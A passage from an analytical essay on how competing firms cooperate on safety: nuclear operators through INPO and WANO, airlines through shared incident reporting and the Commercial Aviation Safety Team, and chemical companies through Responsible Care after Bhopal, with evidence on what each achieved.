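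All these plants were members of INPO throughout, so membership cannot explain why the ones that were sold improved more. Profit might explain it, because an independent producer loses money whenever its reactor stands idle, whereas a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. But competition may have been harmless only because INPO and the NRC were watching. Wolak and Taylor argue that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and a company's finances, and that the rules may need to change.

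INPO can pay for itself even if nobody fears another accident. Place told Camacho that recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors, so avoiding one such shutdown every ten years would roughly cover a reactor's share. Fear is therefore a better explanation for why the companies founded INPO than for why they still support it.

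### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding in the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and INPO's inspectors had missed it on repeated visits. The NRC had missed it too, and had let the company postpone the inspection that would have found it sooner.

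In 2003, after several cases of corrosion, INPO began special visits to look for such leaks. INPO was good at making the whole industry learn from a near miss. But inspectors who come from similar plants may overlook the same things as the people they inspect, and at Davis-Besse everyone seems to have grown used to the signs of a leak.

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, the companies joined operators from around the world in founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to inspect plants and share lessons across borders. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese companies. Gallier quotes Place as saying that INPO helps WANO largely to reduce the risk that a badly run plant elsewhere will harm the plants in INPO's care. This cooperation crosses some serious political divisions, but several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow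 centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine.

Tokyo Electric Power, which owned Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, was a member of WANO. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers put off building defences against one. In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami 14 metres (46 feet) high cut off the power that cooled the plant, and three reactors melted down. WANO's inspectors could have done little about the missing defences, because at the time they concentrated on how well people ran a plant and much less on whether it could withstand the worst natural hazards at its site. No world regulator can close a reactor when its owner ignores advice, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

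The operators had been right that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. After Fukushima, Germany went on to close all its nuclear plants, and a revival that many people had expected in the United States stopped. In the 25 years after Chernobyl, fear of another accident had led the companies to inspect one another, but Fukushima's operator still did not spend the money on a wall to protect the plant from a large tsunami that might never come.

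### Companies that were not there in 1979

Utilities built all the reactors running in the United States at the start of 2026. Some of the startups developing new ones, such as Oklo, plan to own and operate them as well, according to Breakthrough Journal's *The New Nuclear Story* (2026). Many of these startups come from Silicon Valley, and most have never built a reactor.

In April 2026 Camacho reported that several companies developing new reactors were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

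INPO's own figures look less worrying. Eleven reactor developers were in its supplier programme, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements, and it had begun talks with another five. Place said these were most of the leading companies, but that INPO had not spoken to a few, including some in the pilot. Those in the pilot were in a particular hurry because President Trump wanted their first reactors to achieve a sustained chain reaction by 4 July. Five reactor designs reached that point between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

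The startups have some reasons for hesitating besides a lack of fear. INPO developed around large, similar reactors whose owners had few secrets from each other, whereas the startups have competing designs and investors who want to protect those designs. An adviser to Aalo said that INPO's model raises questions for small reactors, and that it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee them. Small reactors also contain less radioactive material, and those below 100 megawatts do not have to contribute to the shared fund under the Price-Anderson Act.

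Scott Morris, a former NRC official, gave Camacho a simpler explanation. He said startups are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly help, and they have not yet seen how INPO makes a plant more reliable. Startups can also free ride, because they benefit from the public confidence that other companies have earned since 1979 whether or not they help maintain it. An accident at one startup's reactor could destroy that confidence for every company.

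Few of the people who run utilities today were in charge in 1979, but every one of their companies still belongs to INPO, so not having lived through an accident is not enough by itself to explain why startups have stayed out. The utilities' leaders inherited an organisation that grades their plants and an insurer that asks about the grades, and the startups have not yet had to face either. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so they may bring in many of the startups once there are reactors to insure. That would suggest that the fear INPO's founders felt still influences companies mainly through the penalties the founders created, and that new companies stay out until those penalties apply to them.

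Meanwhile, changes at the NRC will cut its routine inspections by 40%, the head of the industry's main policy organisation said in May, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. The evidence for that comes from companies that have been in INPO for decades, so it provides little evidence of how a startup outside INPO will run its first reactor.

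## Why do competing airlines and aircraft makers share safety information?

Airlines compete much more directly than the utilities that founded INPO, because they sell seats on the same routes to the same passengers. They still tell one another about their near misses and their pilots' mistakes.

Airlines had no good way to share safety information in 1974. That autumn a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no channel for warning other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Hooey (2021) tells this story in *Aviation Safety Reporting System* to explain the origin of the NASA reporting programme she directs. In her account, United's warning didn't reach TWA because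 there was no channel for it, not because the airlines were rivals.

### Why safety is a poor selling point

Mainstream airlines in the same region have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart, and they hardly ever mention safety in their advertisements. In theory, they ought to compete on it, since two airlines could avoid a price war if one offered very safe flights at a high price and the other offered riskier flights for less. The economist Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, thinks they don't mainly because passengers know so little. Passengers can compare fares and legroom, but they can't see how well an airline maintains its engines, and crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one company. An airline that spent more on safety than its rivals could not charge for it, and advertising a better crash record might only remind people that planes crash.

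An airline therefore gains little by keeping safety information secret. If its pilots discover that the signs at an airport are confusing, hiding this from competitors will not win it any passengers.

Passengers' fear gives airlines another reason to help each other. Savage cites a 1978 study in which people rated 30 risks. Commercial flying had the highest score for dread, far above handguns and motorcycles, because people thought a crash would certainly kill them and they could do nothing to save themselves. People that frightened may stop flying after a crash, whichever airline had it.

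But passengers' ignorance also tempts airlines to cheat. An airline can cut maintenance, charge the usual fare and still go years without a crash. Two American studies that Savage reviews found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, although the link did not hold for the largest airlines. Fear of a crash evidently does not keep every airline careful when money is short.

Pilots have a more personal reason to care, since they are on board. The 67 people killed when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025 included the airliner's two pilots and two flight attendants (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). A badly designed approach to an airport threatens the crews of every airline that uses it. But pilots who admit to a mistake may lose the licence they need to earn a living, so fear of punishment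 can stop the people who know most about the danger from reporting it.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, deals with this problem by using an agency that cannot punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes the agency as a disinterested intermediary.

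Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. NASA returns the strip of the form that has the sender's name on it, as proof that the report arrived, and keeps no record of who sent it. Two experts read each report within three days and, if it describes an urgent hazard, alert whoever can fix it. Staff then remove anything that would identify people or companies and add reports to a database that anyone can search. By 2021 NASA had sent more than 6,800 alerts and notices.

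The protection has limits, which Hooey sets out. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot

- broke the rule by accident,
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence,
- has had no other violation in the past five years, and
- sent NASA a report within ten days.

Some pilots call the report a "Get Out of Jail Free" card (*Increasing safety one report at a time*, General Aviation News, 2012). The nickname suggests that many of them file reports to protect their licences, but a report can warn other crews whatever the sender's motive. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and the number had reached about 61,000 by 2012. More flying may explain part of the growth, but pilots would be unlikely to have sent so many reports if the FAA had often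 used them as evidence.

This protection doesn't cover accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the FAA, investigates them and publishes its findings. An airline therefore can't expect to keep the cause of a crash secret from its rivals, so it has less to lose by discussing the cause with them.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission responded in February 1997 by calling for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. GAO, Congress's auditing office, estimated in 2000 that without such a cut, the United States could have nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007 as flying increased.

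The industry and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to meet the goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in its work, described the team in AeroSafety World (2007). Its members included Boeing and Airbus, engine makers, the airlines' trade associations, unions of pilots and controllers, the FAA and NASA. Each member sent officials senior enough to commit their organization to action. Membership was voluntary, but the team expected every member to support its joint decisions. Members needed permission to pass on one another's sensitive data.

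The team started with the deadliest kinds of accident, including controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts took ten thorough accident reports from several countries, reconstructed the events in each and listed 106 measures that might have prevented the accidents. A second group assessed which measures were affordable, practical and quick enough, and turned the best into eight projects. The team then did the same for landing accidents and for loss of control in flight. By October 2007 it had completed 40 projects and was working on another 25.

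The team expected the work to cost the government and the industry $540 million over 13 years. It estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would cut this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. Even if that estimate were several times too high, the projects would still save much more than they cost. But airlines would not receive all of the savings directly, because insurers pay for most of the damage after a crash.

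### Did the risk really fall by 80%?

Matthews reported that the risk had fallen by 73% by late 2007. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008. The target lies between the two figures, but they seem to measure different things.

The 73% is a modelled estimate of the share of the old risk that the safety projects should have removed, not a count of how many fewer people died. The team's analysts scored past accidents by severity and estimated how much each project would reduce the risk of each accident. They then added up the reductions from the projects that members had put into effect.

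The 83% is the total fall in risk from all causes, and the FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team. Some later accounts leave out these other causes. In McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, a manager at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the team, attributes the whole 83% to the team.

The original goal was for the rate of fatal accidents, while both results are for risk, which also depends on how deadly each accident is. The team measures this in "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one planeload, and an accident that kills a tenth of them counts as a tenth, whatever the aircraft's size. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that add up to 13.9 planeloads. This measure keeps one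 crash of a very large aircraft from dominating the figures, but a single disaster can still change them a great deal from year to year.

The team also began after an unusually bad run of crashes, so the following years would probably have been better even if nobody had done anything. It allowed for this by comparing its progress with the whole decade from 1987 to 1996. But in 1997 many small commuter planes came under the rules for larger airliners, and airlines were replacing old aircraft throughout the period. As with INPO, almost the whole industry took part, which left no outsiders for comparison. The team very likely prevented some crashes, but nobody can say how much of the 83% reduction it caused.

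### Learning from flights that land safely

As crashes became rarer, the team had fewer to learn from. So in 2007 the FAA and the industry began to pool records of ordinary flights in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS. Airlines contribute data from their aircraft's recorders and reports from their staff, and MITRE manages the data and removes details such as the aircraft's tail number.

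The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines would not hand over sensitive data until they had agreed on how MITRE would protect it. The members also agreed that nobody would use the data to punish anyone. Seven airlines joined at the start, according to ASIAS, though McCollum's article says four. Membership later grew to 46 airlines, which together operated more than 99% of American airline flights. Members can compare their own performance with an anonymous average, so an airline can benefit from joining even if it doesn't care about its rivals' passengers.

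One early study was about the alarms that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The pooled reports showed that the alarms sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. Analysts found what was setting them off, and the safety team adopted measures that reduced the false alarms. A single airline would have had far fewer flights in which to find the pattern.

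Airlines share data voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that the two programmes identify, and may watch it more closely if it has not. Since 2018 the FAA has also required scheduled airlines to have a formal system for finding and managing risks.

The 2025 collision near Washington showed that safety data can accumulate without anyone acting on it. ASIAS had begun studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, but the FAA had neither analysed the data properly nor acted in time. The FAA had also failed to act on recommendations from its own local controllers, and the army had taken little part in safety reporting. The NTSB's investigators could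 freely blame the FAA because they did not work for it, but they can only make recommendations. In July 2026 Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, complained that there had been no progress towards closing many of the serious gaps.

### Does a crash hurt the competition?

Every airline has a selfish reason to prevent crashes at any airline if passengers stay at home after one, but competitors may profit if passengers switch airlines instead. Researchers have looked for both effects.

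Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline can't insure itself against losing customers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that crashes in the United States caused little or no loss of demand before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and found only weak signs of a loss after that. Savage puts the loss they found at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. The airlines' share prices also fell, but by very little compared with the total harm to society. An airline that considered only its own losses would therefore take too little care.

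Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. A study of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, which Savage also summarises, found that an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months. Its rivals' overall traffic also fell temporarily, by about 5%.

Share prices give more mixed evidence on whether rival airlines gain from a crash. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, reasoned that if passengers were switching airlines, the rivals that shared the most routes with the crashed airline should gain the most. They found evidence of this, but also evidence that crashes hurt other airlines. Which effect is stronger may depend on the size of the disaster. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters.

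Big airlines also seem reluctant to exploit one another's crashes. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, a study of American crashes between 1984 and 1997, found no sign that large carriers started price wars against a large rival after it had a crash. Passengers did not switch to the other large carriers, and small carriers lost some passengers.

Airlines therefore suffer only partly from each other's accidents, and mostly from the worst ones. A brief 5% fall in traffic is also mild compared with what nuclear companies feared after Three Mile Island, and avoiding it would not justify giving away anything valuable. Airlines cooperate for so small a benefit because sharing safety information does them little harm, as long as nobody can use it against them.

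### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had something to lose by being open about the 737 MAX. Boeing built the plane to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320, and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without extra simulator training, which would save its customers money.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Pilots' manuals did not explain it. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. They had learned that it could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, and they concealed this from the officials deciding how much training pilots needed.

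Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames Boeing's decision to hide the plane's limitations on pressure to catch up with Airbus. That pressure explains why openness would have been expensive, but Airbus was also competing for customers, and competition does not force a company to deceive a regulator.

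Boeing belonged to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team throughout and has also taken part in ASIAS. Neither was likely to uncover the problem before the plane entered service. Flight records can show that an aircraft has behaved strangely, but not what its maker has left out of a manual. ASIAS did study the MAX for unexpected movements of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, but it lists the study under 2019, when at least one of the planes had already crashed.

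When an airline reports a near miss, the report becomes one of millions of anonymous entries, and the airline's passengers never find out. Boeing could not have disclosed the truth about MCAS anonymously, and its airline customers would have cared if the disclosure had led to required simulator training, because they know what that training costs.

Since then, the FAA has done much more of the checking itself. In 2019 it took over the final safety approval of each new MAX, and it did not let Boeing resume that work until September 2025 (The Independent, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). A 2020 law requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to examine how pilots will respond to a design (Military Aerospace, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026).

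These reforms did not stop another serious lapse. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX jets a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 Boeing passed a review that allowed it to raise production to 47 a month, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

The FAA approved the smallest model, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, pilot alerts and engine anti-ice system. The FAA (2026) said its inspectors would stay in Boeing's factories. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the agency approved the largest model, the MAX 10, in October, nearly ten years after Boeing unveiled it. The MAX 10 was the first airliner to meet the 2020 law in full. It has an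 improved version of the system whose faulty readings triggered MCAS, and Boeing plans to install that improved version across the MAX family.

Airlines have kept ordering the 737 MAX, and by the middle of 2026 their orders totaled more than 7,200, according to Boeing (2026). In China, which kept the MAX grounded until 2023, major airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022. The crashes can't fully explain Airbus's success there, because Boeing's long gap between major Chinese orders began in 2017, before either crash. But an airline that distrusts one of the two big manufacturers can usually buy from the other, so Airbus has less reason to fear a Boeing crash than one airline has to fear another's. Congress and the FAA imposed most of the changes since 2019, and the two manufacturers still do not inspect each other's designs the way INPO's members inspect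 each other's reactors.

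## Did chemical companies become safer after Bhopal?

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. The refrigeration unit that could have slowed the reaction was off, and the tower for burning escaping gas was out of service. Poisonous gas spread through the crowded districts nearby while people slept. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll between 3,000 and 10,000, and some estimates reach 20,000.

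The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but other chemical companies soon saw the disaster as their problem too. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled learning that a company with the best record in the world could still suffer if another had an accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, including work that posed no danger to the public. Like nuclear plant owners after Three Mile Island, the companies' leaders feared for their industry's standing, though Bhopal had put none of them in physical danger.

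### A promise with no penalty

The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began a programme in 1985 to help plants prepare for emergencies and talk to their neighbours. In October 1989 its members ratified a much broader programme, Responsible Care, and the association made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, although those living within a few miles of a plant did.

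Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accident prevention, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and relations with neighbours. They described what a company should do, but each company set its own goals. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do so by using less paper in its offices or redesigning a chemical process.

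Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. The association could expel a member that persistently broke its promises, but according to King and Lenox, it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

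Members had also promised to be open about their policies, a promise outsiders could easily test. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners telephoned 192 members' plants in 1992 and asked nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

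### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories have reported their emissions since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

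King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its number of workers and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and their position relative to the rest of the industry improved more slowly. The second finding is weaker, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. The effect in that version can be estimated only from the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period. Members did not improve faster than non-members in any of their analyses.

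The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. The public register could also explain the improvement, since it embarrassed polluters whether or not they were members.

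King and Lenox could not fully rule out that members differed from non-members in ways that affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem by looking at the other plants a company owned. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work, so Dow is more likely to join with all its plants. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions fall when such pressure elsewhere brings the company into the programme, the programme probably caused the fall.

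They found no such fall. In the early version of their study, members' plants did no better than similar plants outside the programme, and by some calculations they emitted 7% to 9% more air pollution per worker. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher. Emissions across the industry were falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of the increase depends on the method, but neither version gives evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

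### Joining for cover

A weak programme can attract the companies that least deserve its good name, a problem economists call adverse selection. If outsiders cannot tell which members keep their promises, they will judge all members by the group's average. Membership then makes a dirty company look cleaner than it is, and may make a clean one look worse than it would alone. After an accident, a careless member can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice, a protection King and Lenox compare to insurance.

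Companies may also relax once they have joined Responsible Care. They may be tempted to free ride, adopting the codes on paper and enjoying the better reputation while skipping the expensive part. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems as a weakness of the programme.

King and Lenox's data only partly fit this account. Members were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and they also worked in dirtier lines. But most of those in the programme in 1990 were there because their trade association had made it compulsory, so they can hardly have joined the association to hide behind a programme that did not yet exist. Companies that joined later were no dirtier than existing members, and clean members did not leave in large numbers. A poor performer may also have a good reason to join, since it has the most to learn from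 the others. The evidence that members failed to improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that they joined in bad faith.

### Why explosions might fall when pollution did not

An accident, not pollution, killed people at Bhopal. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied accidents at 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

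Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members also tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents the same plants would have had outside the programme. To separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used a legal rule on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that had to cut these pollutants under the rule could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment for cutting them should have no direct effect on explosions or falls.

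The table shows the estimates for members' plants, taken from *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the researchers' presentation of the study.

| Accidents a year per 100 members' plants | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents linked to chemical processes or to breaches of related safety rules | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
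| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The study is reasonable evidence that the programme prevented some accidents, but weak evidence of how many. It estimates a 69% cut in serious accidents, which would be remarkable for a scheme without outside checks. The first two differences are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require, and the fall in fatal accidents is not significant. The estimates also imply that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. And the second row covers a subset of the accidents in the first, so its figure of 6.70 cannot really be higher than the 4.31 for accidents of every kind.

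If the programme did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, cost is one likely reason. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention, and that workers have a reason to help because they are the ones who get hurt. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may earn nothing from reducing emissions that the law allows.

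Fear of another Bhopal would also have given companies more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. After 1984, leaks and explosions drew attention because they resembled Bhopal on a smaller scale. Monsanto's director for environmental communication complained that every chemical incident had become a national story. Routine emissions may do more harm over the years, but they produce no single event that can be filmed. At regional meetings every three months, chief executives of leading companies put pressure on those who had not kept to the codes, and an executive who feared another Bhopal would presumably have pressed hardest about accidents.

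The safety gains seem to have come early. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. Fear may have faded with time, or non-members may have caught up. The second explanation has some support, because in 1992 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued rules on dangerous chemical processes that applied to both members and non-members.

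### Did one company's accident still hurt the others?

Responsible Care could also help its members by reassuring the public and investors, whether or not it made plants safer. Barnett and King looked for this effect in share prices. They collected 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. The sample had 735 companies.

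Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, the average fall was about 1.1%. That was almost as much as the company that had the accident typically lost, which was about 1.4% over the whole period. After the programme began, the fall in other companies' share prices was negligible.

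Barnett and King found that the time elapsed since Bhopal did not explain investors' calmer reaction to accidents, which suggests investors were not simply forgetting the disaster. New laws do not easily explain it either, because they covered every company, while Barnett and King found the improvement concentrated in accidents at members' plants. But when a member had an accident, the calmer reaction helped non-members' shares as much as members', so a company outside the programme could get this protection without paying for it.

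Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly by giving people information. Members arranged thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency advice service. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. He also praised the company for being open and honest, and if it was, his new confidence was reasonable. Yet members as a group had not cut their pollution faster than other companies, and the campaigners' telephone calls suggest that many plants were less open than the one he toured.

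This success may even have weakened the case for making plants safer. The companies had started to cooperate because an accident at one could hurt the others. Once advertising and plant tours had broken that link, a careful company had less reason to correct a careless one. King and Lenox make a related point by comparing the companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. The fishermen are protecting the fish and go hungry if the agreement fails, whereas the chemical companies were protecting a reputation, which they could do by changing people's opinions.

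### When outside checks became compulsory

By 2002 the programme's managers were ready to change it. Its vice president, Terry Yosie, said that they were taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously, and that a new compulsory security scheme included outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

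Critics had wanted this remedy, but it made little measurable difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. The change in members' accidents after certification began was not significantly different from the change at other plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions at 821 plants. An early version found that certification reduced pollution, but the published version found no discernible effect on average.

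In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had enough selfish reasons to prevent accidents, so the auditors could add little. That would not explain the result for pollution. Another possibility is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for planning, checking and correcting its work, but a company can have excellent procedures and still choose modest goals. King and Lenox had called for well-informed outsiders who could also impose penalties, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could when it backed INPO, the stronger programme that nuclear operators had built.

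### What the law required

Congress also passed laws on chemical safety. A 1986 law made American plants tell emergency planners and the public about their dangerous chemicals, and created the register of emissions that King and Lenox later used. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for preventing accidental releases. Those rules and OSHA's apply to companies regardless of whether they fear a disaster or belong to a trade association.

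Europe had acted before Bhopal, after a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin in July 1976. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982, and the current version dates from 2012. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must write a safety report, have emergency plans and tell the public about the risks. National authorities normally inspect them every year. Where an accident at one site could set off another next door, the law requires the operators to cooperate by exchanging information, even if they are competitors.

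American rules have changed with each administration. The EPA strengthened them in January 2017, repealed several of the main additions in 2019 and strengthened them again in 2024, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The 2024 rule gave companies until May 2028 to meet one set of duties, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Some states and industry groups challenged the rule in court.

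In February 2026 the EPA proposed to weaken its rule on preventing chemical accidents. The changes would affect outside audits, workers' part in safety planning and the information that plants must give the public, among other things. Existing plants would no longer have to study whether they could use safer technology, as Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA argues that some of the duties repeat OSHA's and that it has no specific data showing that others have reduced or would reduce accidents.

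The EPA expects the changes to save companies about $240 million a year, or roughly $20,000 for each of the nearly 12,000 plants covered. Earthjustice, a legal campaign group that opposes the proposal, says in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that accidents at these plants have killed 113 people and caused $6.74 billion in property damage since 2004. That is about $300 million of damage a year, so the stricter rules would have to prevent most of it to pay for themselves on property alone. That comparison leaves out the deaths, the more than 20,000 people who were injured or sought treatment, and the chance of an accident much worse than any in the past twenty years, such as one on the scale of Bhopal.

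The American Chemistry Council, which still runs Responsible Care, was among the groups that had urged the EPA to undo the 2024 rule because of its cost, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections*. Members already doing what the rule required would have had something to gain from keeping it, because it would have imposed the same cost on competitors outside the programme. The Council's opposition therefore suggests that the rule required much more than its members had promised one another.

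The proposal had not become final by late September 2026, but the EPA relaxed other requirements around that time. Under a rule published on 25 September, a plant's main air-pollution permit need not include the general legal duty to prevent dangerous releases, although it must still include the more specific accident rules (National Law Review, *What's New in New Source Review?*, 2026). In October the EPA gave plants near water three more years, until June 2030, to submit plans for their worst possible chemical spills (National Law Review, *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements*).

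### Owners who lived beside the works

Union Carbide's executives lived on a different continent from Bhopal, while DuPont's founders lived close enough to their mills to be hurt by an explosion. Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, a French immigrant, started making gunpowder beside Brandywine Creek in Delaware in 1802 and built his family's house on the slope above the mills.

DuPont's mills had three thick stone walls, with a light roof and a flimsy fourth side facing the creek, so that an explosion would blow out over the water instead of into the next building. According to company tradition, nobody could work in a new mill until a senior manager had run it himself. DuPont later sold safety training to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason to repeat that story, but the stone walls still stand as evidence of the design.

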